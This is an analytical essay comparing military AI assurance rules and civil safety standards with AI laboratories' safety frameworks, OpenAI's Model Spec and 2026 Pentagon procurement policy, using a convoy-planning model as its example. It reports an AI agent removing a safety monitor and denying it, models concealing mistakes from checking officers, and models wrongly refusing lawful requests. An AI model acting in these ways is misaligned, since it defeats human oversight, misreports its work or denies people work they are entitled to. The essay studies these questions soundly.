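The ministry must have the same confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it builds. Its teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence. For safety-related uses, suppliers must also show that they have suitable people, processes, experience and evidence. A supplier that builds on someone else's software needs "compelling arguments" that doing so has not undermined confidence in the result.

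Frontier laboratories would probably find JSP 936's data requirement the hardest to meet. It calls for assured and documented provenance for all training and testing data, including its legal and ethical compliance. Laboratories train their models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, and rarely disclose the details. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, the Alan Turing Institute's summary of CETaS's method, lists suppliers' possible reluctance to share information as one of the method's limitations.

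A project team that cannot comply with the rules can tailor them if it assesses and manages the extra risk. In its cover note, the ministry says the document is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, which found eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including the adequacy of evidence.

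In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, a ministry body, published a practitioner's handbook with more detail. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the handbook, the handbook includes templates for model cards, which are short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits. Projects also need system cards, which record the risks and environment of the whole system. Laboratories publish documents with the same names, but a laboratory's system card cannot describe a military setting that the laboratory doesn't know about, such as a particular convoy.

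### How a system does it, and what it does

The ministry does not publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable AI systems. In its view, compliance depends not on what a system does but on "how it does it". It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out safely and ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a given idea could be made to comply.

Software that picks out possible targets in drone video could show each one to a trained analyst who has other sources and enough time to use them, or it could pass coordinates straight to a weapon. A list of permitted uses might well cover both versions with a single entry, "target identification". Under JSP 936, the first could comply, but the second would need evidence of some other form of meaningful human control.

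An AI company's usage policy often works the other way. If it bars using a model to select targets, both versions break it, and more training for the analyst makes no difference. The company may have no alternative to this seemingly crude rule, because it usually cannot see into a classified network and so cannot judge whether the analyst really has enough time. It can at least state which uses it does not want.

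The ministry's approach has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the judgment to an institution that wants the system. "Meaningful human control" can exist on paper while the analyst approves everything. JSP 936 guards against this by sending riskier projects to more senior people. Projects with the lowest risk ratings stay with the organisation running them, while those with the highest go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. But outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project that worked with the ministry's scientists, describes the ethical risk toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936 as unavailable to the general public.

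Some bans on particular uses of AI are based on concerns about how well a system works. In *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, the trade body techUK discusses the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had argued that current systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the US government disagreed. techUK says the two sides had no shared basis for settling the matter, and calls this an assurance failure. That seems right about the reliability argument, because good evidence about performance could in principle settle whether a model is reliable enough, though it could not settle an objection to autonomous weapons as such.

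### A monitor that can overrule the model

Military aircraft have their own regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice is guidance rather than a new regulation, and it doesn't specifically cover logistics software such as the convoy planner.

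According to the regulator's notice, AI differs most from ordinary software in its detailed requirements and in how engineers verify them, which can create risks that are "difficult to quantify" in a safety case. The notice says it is not currently possible to prescribe how to resolve these problems "without architectural mitigation". Suppliers should still include all the associated risks in the safety case and state how uncertain their estimates are.

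Architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the system so that a failure of the learned part does less harm. For example, a reconnaissance drone might use a learned model to steer around obstacles. Engineers put a short conventional program between the model and the flight controls, and this program reads a radar altimeter. If the model's command would take the drone within 30 metres of the ground, the program discards the command and makes the drone climb. Engineers can trace every line of the program to a requirement and test the program thoroughly.

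Suppose the model commands a dangerous descent once in 1,000 flying hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a crash from this cause happens about once in 10 million hours. If the model makes this error ten times as often as the engineers estimated, such a crash still happens about once in a million hours. The monitor therefore makes it less dangerous to underestimate the model's error rate, although that rate is just as hard to measure.

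This works because "too close to the ground" is easy to define and an altimeter can detect it without relying on the model. It would not have worked at Minab, because no short program can detect that a building marked as military is really a school. Much of a language model's output is similarly hard to check. A monitor for the convoy planner could block a route through a reported minefield, but it could not detect that a persuasive paragraph about road conditions was wrong. The regulator has in mind monitors that engineers build "using traditional techniques", whereas the filters that laboratories put around their models are often learned models themselves.

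For early uses in aircraft, the regulator recommends training a model on large, high-quality datasets and then leaving it fixed. It also recommends using the model only within a defined operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as daylight flight below a certain wind speed. A system that keeps adapting in flight would bring "significant certification challenges" if it performed a safety function. On smaller drones that do not need full certification, an adaptive system might need a manual override or a kill switch.

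Testing alone is not enough for the regulator, because nobody can test every foreseeable condition. A laboratory would therefore need to offer more than a long list of test scores. The regulator also expects "appropriate development assurance", meaning evidence that the developers worked in a way that finds and corrects errors. Where no suitable standard exists, the supplier can still argue that the system is safe using trials, analysis and continued monitoring for signs that it is unsafe.

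### What the civil standards allow

Defence suppliers often build on civil standards, and the ministry encourages this. The broadest is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and deals mainly with *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Here, only the reliability of the protective equipment contributes directly to safety.

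Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would rise to a dangerous level once every five years, and the owners can tolerate an explosion once in 2,500 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in every 500 times the plant needs it, which puts it at safety integrity level 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. The 2010 edition marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 and above, though a supplier could still try to justify it to an assessor.

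IEC 61508 does not explicitly require a safety case, so a British defence supplier has to build one from the results of applying it. The standard's AI companion, the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs extra methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for the third. A large language model making decisions inside a safety function would probably fall in the third class. The report gives guidance, not requirements, so a supplier cannot be certified against it.

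Other industries are also adding to their existing standards rather than replacing them. ISO 8800, published in late 2024, extends the main safety standard for road vehicles to AI, according to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026). CENELEC's draft amendment for European railways, *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI but leaves the core software requirements unchanged.

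UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first issued in 2020, is closest to the British approach. The manufacturer has to write a safety case that covers the vehicle, its machine learning and its maintenance, and keep checking that case against experience on the road. The standard doesn't prescribe the technology or set a pass mark for road tests, but the manufacturer has to justify its choices in the safety case.

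In aviation, *assurance* usually refers to the development process. Regulators trust airliner software largely because its developers wrote detailed requirements and checked each step against them, which is difficult when a model learns its behaviour from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the choice of data, the training and the testing. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

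SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Slides from August 2025 gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the committee's main guidelines, ED-324/ARP6983 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In October 2025, the Military Aviation Authority still listed the work as in development.

The documents differ most on models that keep learning:

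| Document | A model that keeps learning in service | A model with no fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Allowed if the team plans how to control the changes and retests the model | In scope, but each use needs its own risk rating |
| Military Aviation Authority notice | Discouraged for safety functions | Outside the recommended route, which needs defined operating conditions |
| IEC 61508 | No special route; changes to safety software need fresh analysis | No route, because the standard starts from a defined safety function |
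| UL 4600 | Not banned, but the safety case must justify the changes | No route without a defined vehicle and operating conditions |
| EASA concept paper | Excluded; the model must be fixed at approval | No route without a defined use and operating conditions |
| SAE and EUROCAE guidelines | Outside the planned first edition, which is for models fixed after training | No route without a defined function in an aircraft |

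A general-purpose model could still qualify for one of these routes if an engineer froze it and gave it a single job, such as reading runway signs. But the supplier would need evidence about the training data for that job, and a smaller model trained only on runway signs would usually be easier to justify.

Freezing a model is also harder when the customer reaches it over a network. Even if the model doesn't learn from its users, its behaviour can change overnight when the vendor installs a new version. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, so a ministry team would want a contract that lets it decide when updates happen. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points to a research framework called the Evidential Tool Bus as a way to produce a new, timestamped assurance record with every software patch. A regulator could then see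 what had changed and when, but somebody would still have to check whether the new version avoids mines.

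## The laboratory view: safety is preventing severe harm from a general-purpose model

A laboratory has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has given it a specific job. The same model will plan convoy routes for one customer, mark homework for another and answer a biology student's questions about growing bacteria. An engineer following the American or British standards would ask which system the model belongs to, and would find thousands, most of which don't exist yet. The laboratory can examine the model that all these systems share, but it cannot analyse the hazards of each system.

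Misuse is a further reason why protection has to come with the model. System safety depends on an operator who wants to avoid accidents. An army will pay for a second source of mine reports because it wants its trucks to arrive, but someone trying to make a nerve agent wants the harm and will not install a monitor to prevent it. The model's protection also has to work with little information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist.

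A model may also act on aims that nobody specified. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a case, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which one of the company's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The calculation for the reconnaissance drone's monitor assumed independent failures, which no longer holds if the model can disable the monitor.

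Finally, some of these harms are too large to let happen once and then learn from. The Air Force gave up fly-fix-fly, the practice of fixing faults after accidents revealed them, when a single accident could involve a nuclear weapon. A laboratory can make the same argument about a pandemic.

These are good reasons to start with the model, but not to consider only the model. OpenAI itself writes that "Safety is much more than model behavior", and safety engineers doubt that anyone can call a model safe before someone has decided how it will be used.

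### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

A frontier safety framework is a laboratory's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which protections it applies if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

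The company first identifies a disaster and works out which capability would make it possible. In one of these threat models, a person with a little scientific training wants to release a pathogen but cannot do the laboratory work without help. The most common threat models cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable models.

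Next, the company sets a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. If 2 novices in 100 could complete a laboratory procedure with those tools, and 12 in 100 could do it with the model, the model's contribution is the extra 10. The definition gives no figure for "meaningful", so somebody has to judge whether 10 is enough. The fixed date helps because a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a meaningful difference.

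Testers then measure what the model can do. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, helped novices, and tested whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability because a model may be able to carry out a request it refuses, and a determined attacker may get past the refusal. METR found a commitment to draw out full ability in seven of the twelve policies.

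Scores on a capability test mean almost the opposite of scores on a reliability test. A high score is worrying when the test measures whether a model can help with biological weapons, whereas a high score on ordinary routing requests would be reassuring about the convoy planner. In the weapons test, one impressive success may also matter more than many failures.

If the model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards. Some, such as refusals, filters and access checks, limit what users can get from the model. Others protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the filters and retrain it not to refuse. All twelve policies include the first kind and eleven include the second.

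The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's policy is not to release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its Critical thresholds are for capabilities that would create a new kind of threat, and a model that reaches one requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

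This decision resembles risk acceptance in the American military standard, but the company making it also hopes to sell the model. OpenAI has no obvious counterpart to the Pentagon's user representative, because most of the people a pathogen would kill are not its customers.

The thresholds also leave out how many people are likely to attempt an attack. Nobody has good data on this, though the omission looks serious to anyone used to a risk matrix. Laboratories instead grade models by capability, much as MIL-STD-882E grades software by its degree of control.

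### What three frameworks cover

METR's comparison gives the policies of the three best-known laboratories as they stood in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Policy | Harms covered | A threshold for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomous AI research | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in obtaining and using CBRN weapons |
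| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to novices creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds to the expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

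Google DeepMind's list is the broadest of the three and the only one with misalignment as a separate category. The weapons thresholds are similar.

None of these lists includes ordinary unreliability. A convoy-planning model that chose a mined road once in fifty trips would cross no threshold. Cohere's policy comes closest of the twelve, since the harms it covers include insecure code and illegally discriminatory results.

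Military use is not a category either, though governments do appear as possible misusers. One of Anthropic's higher thresholds was for a model that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. Laboratories deal with their own military customers through usage policies and contracts.

Anthropic has since changed its approach. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports. Notes on the old system of safety levels are in an appendix. Anthropic announced in April that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and would have to approve the reviewers. The public roadmap leaves out some details, partly to avoid helping attackers, but Anthropic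 gives the full text to the trust, the board and all full-time employees.

Outsiders disagreed about the change. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company would not keep. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both seem right. A promise to stop is worth little if competition will make the company abandon it, but people who planned around the promise have still lost something.

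The speed at which safety frameworks are revised is itself a problem for defence buyers. Anthropic's framework went from version 2.2 to 3.4 in about seven months after METR's comparison, while the Pentagon has amended MIL-STD-882E once since 2012. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it means that a contract citing "the vendor's safety framework" should give a version number.

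### Five jobs called safety

The frameworks cover only part of what laboratories call safety. The term covers at least five jobs, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. The right-hand column of the table below lists the terms the laboratories use where an engineer might have expected "reliability" or "assurance".

| Job | What could go wrong with the convoy planner | The laboratories' terms |
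|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model hides a mistake from the officer who checks its routes | "Reliability and trust"; tests of behaviour |
| Misuse prevention | A soldier gets help from it in making a nerve agent | "Robust and effective safeguards"; capability evaluations |
| Content policy | It insults the planner, or lectures him about war | "Predictable" defaults |
| Security | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights | "Security controls" |
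| Societal impact | Officers forget how to plan routes themselves | "Resilience" |

None of these jobs is mainly meant to keep the trucks off mined roads. Laboratories do work on accuracy, since customers won't pay for a model that is often wrong, but they tend to treat it as a matter of capability rather than safety.

In the April 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) listed "execution errors", such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, separately from harmful instructions as a way models cause harm. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October 2026 edition instead lists manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures originating with the model. The last category combines execution errors with misaligned goals, which Mowshowitz would have kept separate.

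Hazard analysis starts with the mined road, whatever led the model to choose it, so a safety engineer might not mind the merger at first. But the remedy depends on the cause. Better maps would help a model that makes honest mistakes, but not one that conceals its mistakes, and an officer checking the second model's routes could not rely on its explanations.

In its March 2026 essay on the Spec, OpenAI writes that as systems become more autonomous, reliability and trust will depend increasingly on skills such as communicating uncertainty, respecting the limits of a task and avoiding bad surprises. This is closer to what people mean by a reliable colleague than to reliability in engineering, which is defined for a stated period and stated conditions. Engineers could still measure parts of it, such as how well the model communicates uncertainty. If the model gives a 99% chance that each of 1,000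 roads is clear, about ten should turn out to be mined. If forty do, the model is overconfident.

The laboratories use other names, such as evaluation, external review and accountability, for much of what an engineer would call assurance. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. Good results on these scenarios are evidence only about similar cases.

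Alignment work has recently begun to include something like accident reporting. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Military safety officers would recognise this process, but OpenAI's reporting is voluntary.

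### Alignment in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is the fullest public account of what OpenAI means by an aligned model. The company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

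It would be easy to conclude that instructions now come before preventing harm, but the order of the values does not decide conflicts. Each principle has an authority level, and the higher level prevails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the previous one, describes five levels:

- **Root.** Nothing in a conversation can override these rules.
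- **System.** OpenAI sets these according to the product or the user's age, and neither developers nor users can change them.
- **Developer.** A company that builds an application on the model can change these.
- **User.** Users can switch these off by asking explicitly.
- **Guideline.** These give way whenever the context makes it clear that the user would prefer something else.

If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard safety rule overrides the request. If a user asks the model to mock him, the request overrides a weaker rule against abuse. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify the business. The model should therefore usually follow instructions, except for a fairly short list of serious harms, where minimising harm takes priority.

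In the convoy system, the contractor is the developer and the planner is the user. The contractor can restrict the model to questions about routes, and the planner can ask for shorter answers, but neither can get help with a nerve agent. OpenAI calls this ranking the "chain of command" and places itself above all users, including generals.

Suppose the planner asks for the fastest road, and there is an old report of mines on it. Under the new Spec, following an instruction means working out what the person is trying to achieve, so the model should mention the report. It is less clear what the model should do if the planner insists. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's general position as warning people and then letting them make their own mistakes, but here the drivers would suffer for the planner's mistake. The Spec requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people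 beyond what social norms allow, and it is unclear whether an impatient order from the planner counts as that permission.

In October, OpenAI moved this rule about side effects from the Root level to the User level. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice. He also notes that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of Root rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and breaches of the law; an army would probably have preferred the old emphasis.

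The main addition at the Root level is a duty to support human oversight. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, even if it is confident that they are wrong. It must not hide relevant information from them or evade monitoring. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real during apparent tests, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. OpenAI's reason is that safety measurements are accurate only if the model behaves the same way in training, testing and service.

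OpenAI's "red lines" take precedence over all this and apply to every use of its models. They exclude helping with violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left them unchanged. The October 2025 edition gives crimes against humanity as an example of such violence (OpenAI, 2025). The red lines are the closest the Spec comes to discussing war, but they list what no customer may do and offer little guidance on how well a model should perform a permitted military task.

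OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and says that its models do not yet fully follow it. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The Spec therefore differs from an engineering specification, which a truck manufacturer, for example, must fully meet before delivering vehicles. A buyer can use the Spec to learn what OpenAI is aiming for, but needs separate evidence of what a given model does.

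Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Two models could therefore each meet its own developer's standard for alignment and still respond differently to the same planner.

### How the word widened

The range of work that laboratories call safety reflects a wider change in the word's meaning. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare current usage with safety engineers' definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who found that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker ones. It later came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal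 creep), and milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts (vertical creep).

"Safety" has expanded to cover social injustice, the possible extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, and milder harms, mostly to mental wellbeing. A British government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, discussed bias and disruption to labour markets. Fearnley and Habli cite a study of character-based chatbots in which the mental state of more than a third of regular users deteriorated. They attribute much of the expansion to the technology itself, since older machines could injure people but could not make them lonelier through conversation.

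Fearnley and Habli's evidence that "safety" is now used broadly is convincing, but whether this is "creep" depends on which meaning you start from. The researchers who followed Bostrom and Yudkowsky began with extinction, so for them, including a truck hitting a mine would extend the term. Extinction is also a doubtful example of a new kind of harm, because it would kill people, and engineers have always counted deaths. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy. That harm is new, although much of the public worry is about the deaths.

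Supporters of a broad definition say a narrow one excludes some real harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2023 that the government's definition should cover accidents, misuse, harm to society and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes dealing with risks to human rights and democracy.

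Critics think the word "safety" has lost its meaning, but they disagree about whether it has become too broad or too narrow. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched it to "Pretty much all values under the sun". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to the focus on extinction, which they think may have overshadowed decades of work on making systems robust.

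Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the expansion. Risk assessments may catch more kinds of harm, and people who write safety cases have to state which harms they mean. The drawbacks they describe include growing conflict between factions in the field. They do not say whether the expansion was good overall.

The first benefit seems real. A chatbot that gradually harms a lonely person would probably not count as a mishap under MIL-STD-882E, and it crosses no threshold in the three frameworks above, so somebody had to broaden the meaning of "safety" before anyone would look for such harm under that heading. The second benefit depends on people stating which harms they mean, because a company can talk about safety in the broad sense while its framework commits it to testing for only a few severe harms.

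The meaning of "safety" can also narrow again. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute counted systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The government has since renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

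## The buyer's view in 2026: a model that declines lawful orders is unreliable

Much of the Pentagon's AI policy in 2026 treats a model's refusal as an equipment failure, which is how it looks to an officer who needed the answer. There is a strong case for this view, though the model's developer may see the refusal as a safeguard working.

In a democracy, voters choose the government, and commanders may use only the force that domestic law and the law of war allow. Unelected people write an AI company's usage policy and can change it when they like. A general who dislikes a lawful order cannot veto it, so it is hard to see why a vendor should be able to. The Pentagon made roughly this argument to Anthropic in February. According to GovConWire, the department replied that it follows the law, so the company should allow every lawful use.

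A commander also has to know what equipment will do before relying on it. If a model's specification is to help with any lawful order, every refusal of one makes it less reliable in the engineering sense, whatever the reason. Small refusal rates add up over many requests. Suppose that planning one night's supply convoys takes 20 requests, and the model wrongly declines one request in 100. If the refusals are independent, the planner has about an 18% chance of at least one refusal that night. In practice, refusals would probably cluster around requests that mention explosives or casualties, which are most common in combat.

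Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose officers plan 1,000 convoys a year by hand and ten of them hit mines. A model that works would cut this to four, but testing it takes three months, during which an average of 1.5 more convoys would hit mines than if the army had used the model at once. Now suppose the model has a hidden flaw that would raise the figure to 30 a year, and that without a test the army would take three months to notice. In that time, five more convoys would hit mines than if officers had kept planning by hand. On these numbers, the army should skip the test if the chance of such a flaw is below about 23%. The argument for speed can therefore be correct, but somebody has to know roughly how likely a flaw is, and testing is the main way to find out.

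### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth turned the argument for speed into policy on 9 January 2026 with *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He tells senior leaders in the memo that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment. The memo was one of three issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

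He may have been thinking of offices rather than models. Elsewhere in the memo, he uses the word for agreement between policies, as when he orders that existing AI guidance "aligns with the directives" it contains. The surrounding paragraph is about adoption rates and how quickly the department learns. On this reading, he was telling officials not to wait until everyone agreed, which is ordinary management advice.

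He could also have meant alignment with a vendor's values, including its views about war. A later passage is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and a buyer who thinks this way would not mind if a model fell short of its maker's ideals.

"Imperfect alignment" still most likely means what the laboratories mean by it, since the phrase is common in AI research and Hegseth deals with slow offices separately. But this reading fits badly with the rest of the buyer's case. A buyer who wants predictable equipment should care a great deal about alignment, because a misaligned model that plans convoys might hide a mistake from the officer who approves its routes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exists largely to stop weapons from doing things their commanders did not intend.

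Because the sentence is ambiguous, a program manager could cite it to skip a test for concealment, even though Hegseth may only have been complaining about meetings.

### A departure from system safety as well

The memo differs from the Pentagon's own safety engineering about as much as it does from the laboratories' approach to safety. The word "safety" does not appear in its unclassified text. Under MIL-STD-882E, a named official accepts the risk from a particular hazard in a particular system, whereas Hegseth accepts a whole class of risk for every system at once, before anyone has listed the hazards.

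Hegseth's passage on testing can be read in two ways. He wants to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", the security approvals that software needs on military networks, "test and evaluation and certification", and several other things. This could mean removing obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself an obstacle. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) interprets the passage as a call to spend less time on evaluation and certification, which is a reasonable aim if the tests stay as informative as before.

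The memo also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. A Pentagon instruction sets the rules on who accepts which risks, and a directive sets those on autonomous weapons, so the board could apparently waive much of both. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for setting up the board and also sets the testing and safety-certification standards for autonomous weapons.

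Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" because, he says, the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. But a new model is a new configuration, so engineers have to repeat at least some of the safety work. An Improbable rating needs three million flawless trials, which is 100,000 a day for 30 days, and no convoy program will run that many. The program could instead rely on a safeguard outside the model, such as software that blocks routes through reported minefields, or an official could accept a higher risk with every release.

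The memo launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects", for which Hegseth wants "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". This is close to the old fly-fix-fly method. It suits GenAI.mil, which gives commercial models to the department's three million staff, because most failures there will be bad drafts and wrong summaries. The memo sets the same standard of execution for Agent Network, where the method is a poor fit because the project covers battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

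A safety engineer would still approve of parts of the memo. Each project has a single accountable leader, and quick feedback from the field can reveal hazards that analysts missed. MIL-STD-882E also remains in force. However, the memo says that future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions, so a manager who suspends a model to investigate a near miss will lower one of the measures that determine its funding.

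### "Any lawful use" and "model objectivity"

The memo redefines "responsible AI" to mean that models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and must be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the department's digital and AI office 90 days, until about 9 April, to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity". He gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until about 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

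The Pentagon had not made that language public in February, according to Inside Government Contracts. But by early May, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had signed contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their technology in classified settings, according to NCT, a news aggregator that cites *The Guardian*.

A contract like this settles what the military has permission to do with the model, but not whether the model is fit to do it. A winch maker restricts lawful uses when it states a load limit, and no navy would call that a veto. A vendor's rule against using its model to choose targets might express a moral objection, or it might be like a load limit, based on evidence that the model chooses badly. The memo's wording excludes the rule in either case.

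The Pentagon could reply that a program manager remains free to adopt the limit, in which case a government official would make the decision and answer for it. That is a good reply as long as the vendor shares what it knows and the program has time to check.

"Objectivity" is harder to write into a contract. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic, Dalton, who called the 90-day deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". Dalton also feared that "any lawful use" would let contractors do what they liked with intelligence data. In the memo, though, the phrase follows a complaint about vendors' usage policies, so it most naturally refers to the government's use of the AI.

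The Pentagon issued further guidance on 20 October in a memo from John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo implements a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

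Compliance is mandatory, but officials can adapt the wording of Tenaglia's three templates to the context and risk of each purchase. The office that wants a model uses one template to choose what the vendor must disclose, and the other two provide language for the solicitation and the contract. The guidance also notes that a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer does.

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty would be useful in the convoy planner, which should alert the officer when two mine reports conflict. Political neutrality has little bearing on whether the planner avoids mined roads. Truthfulness has limits too, because a model that accurately repeats an out-of-date record is still wrong. The intelligence files on the school at Minab were out of date.

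### The civilian clause, from February to October

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, tried to write similar terms for the civilian government. It published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, though the document is dated February. Most of the draft protected government data. Agencies would own whatever they typed into a model and whatever it produced. Vendors could not train models on that data, and their staff could look at it only when strictly necessary.

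The title was probably not meant to mislead, since "basic safeguarding" was already the name of a federal contract clause about protecting information on contractors' computers. But laboratories use "safeguards" to mean things like filters and refusals, which the draft weakened. It gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing "to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

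Vendors would not have had to retrain their models. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the ban was aimed at the layer around a model: its filters, standing instructions and use restrictions. A vendor could have been in breach if a filter blocked a request, but apparently would not have had to change a model that had learned in training to decline the same request, even though the user would see much the same refusal.

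The ban might also have covered ordinary engineering limits. If a contractor set the convoy planner to return no route when its latest mine report was more than six hours old, the planner would be refusing under the contractor's own policy. Baker Botts similarly argues that developers often make a model decline questions it cannot answer reliably, so removing those refusals could breach the draft's separate duty to be truthful.

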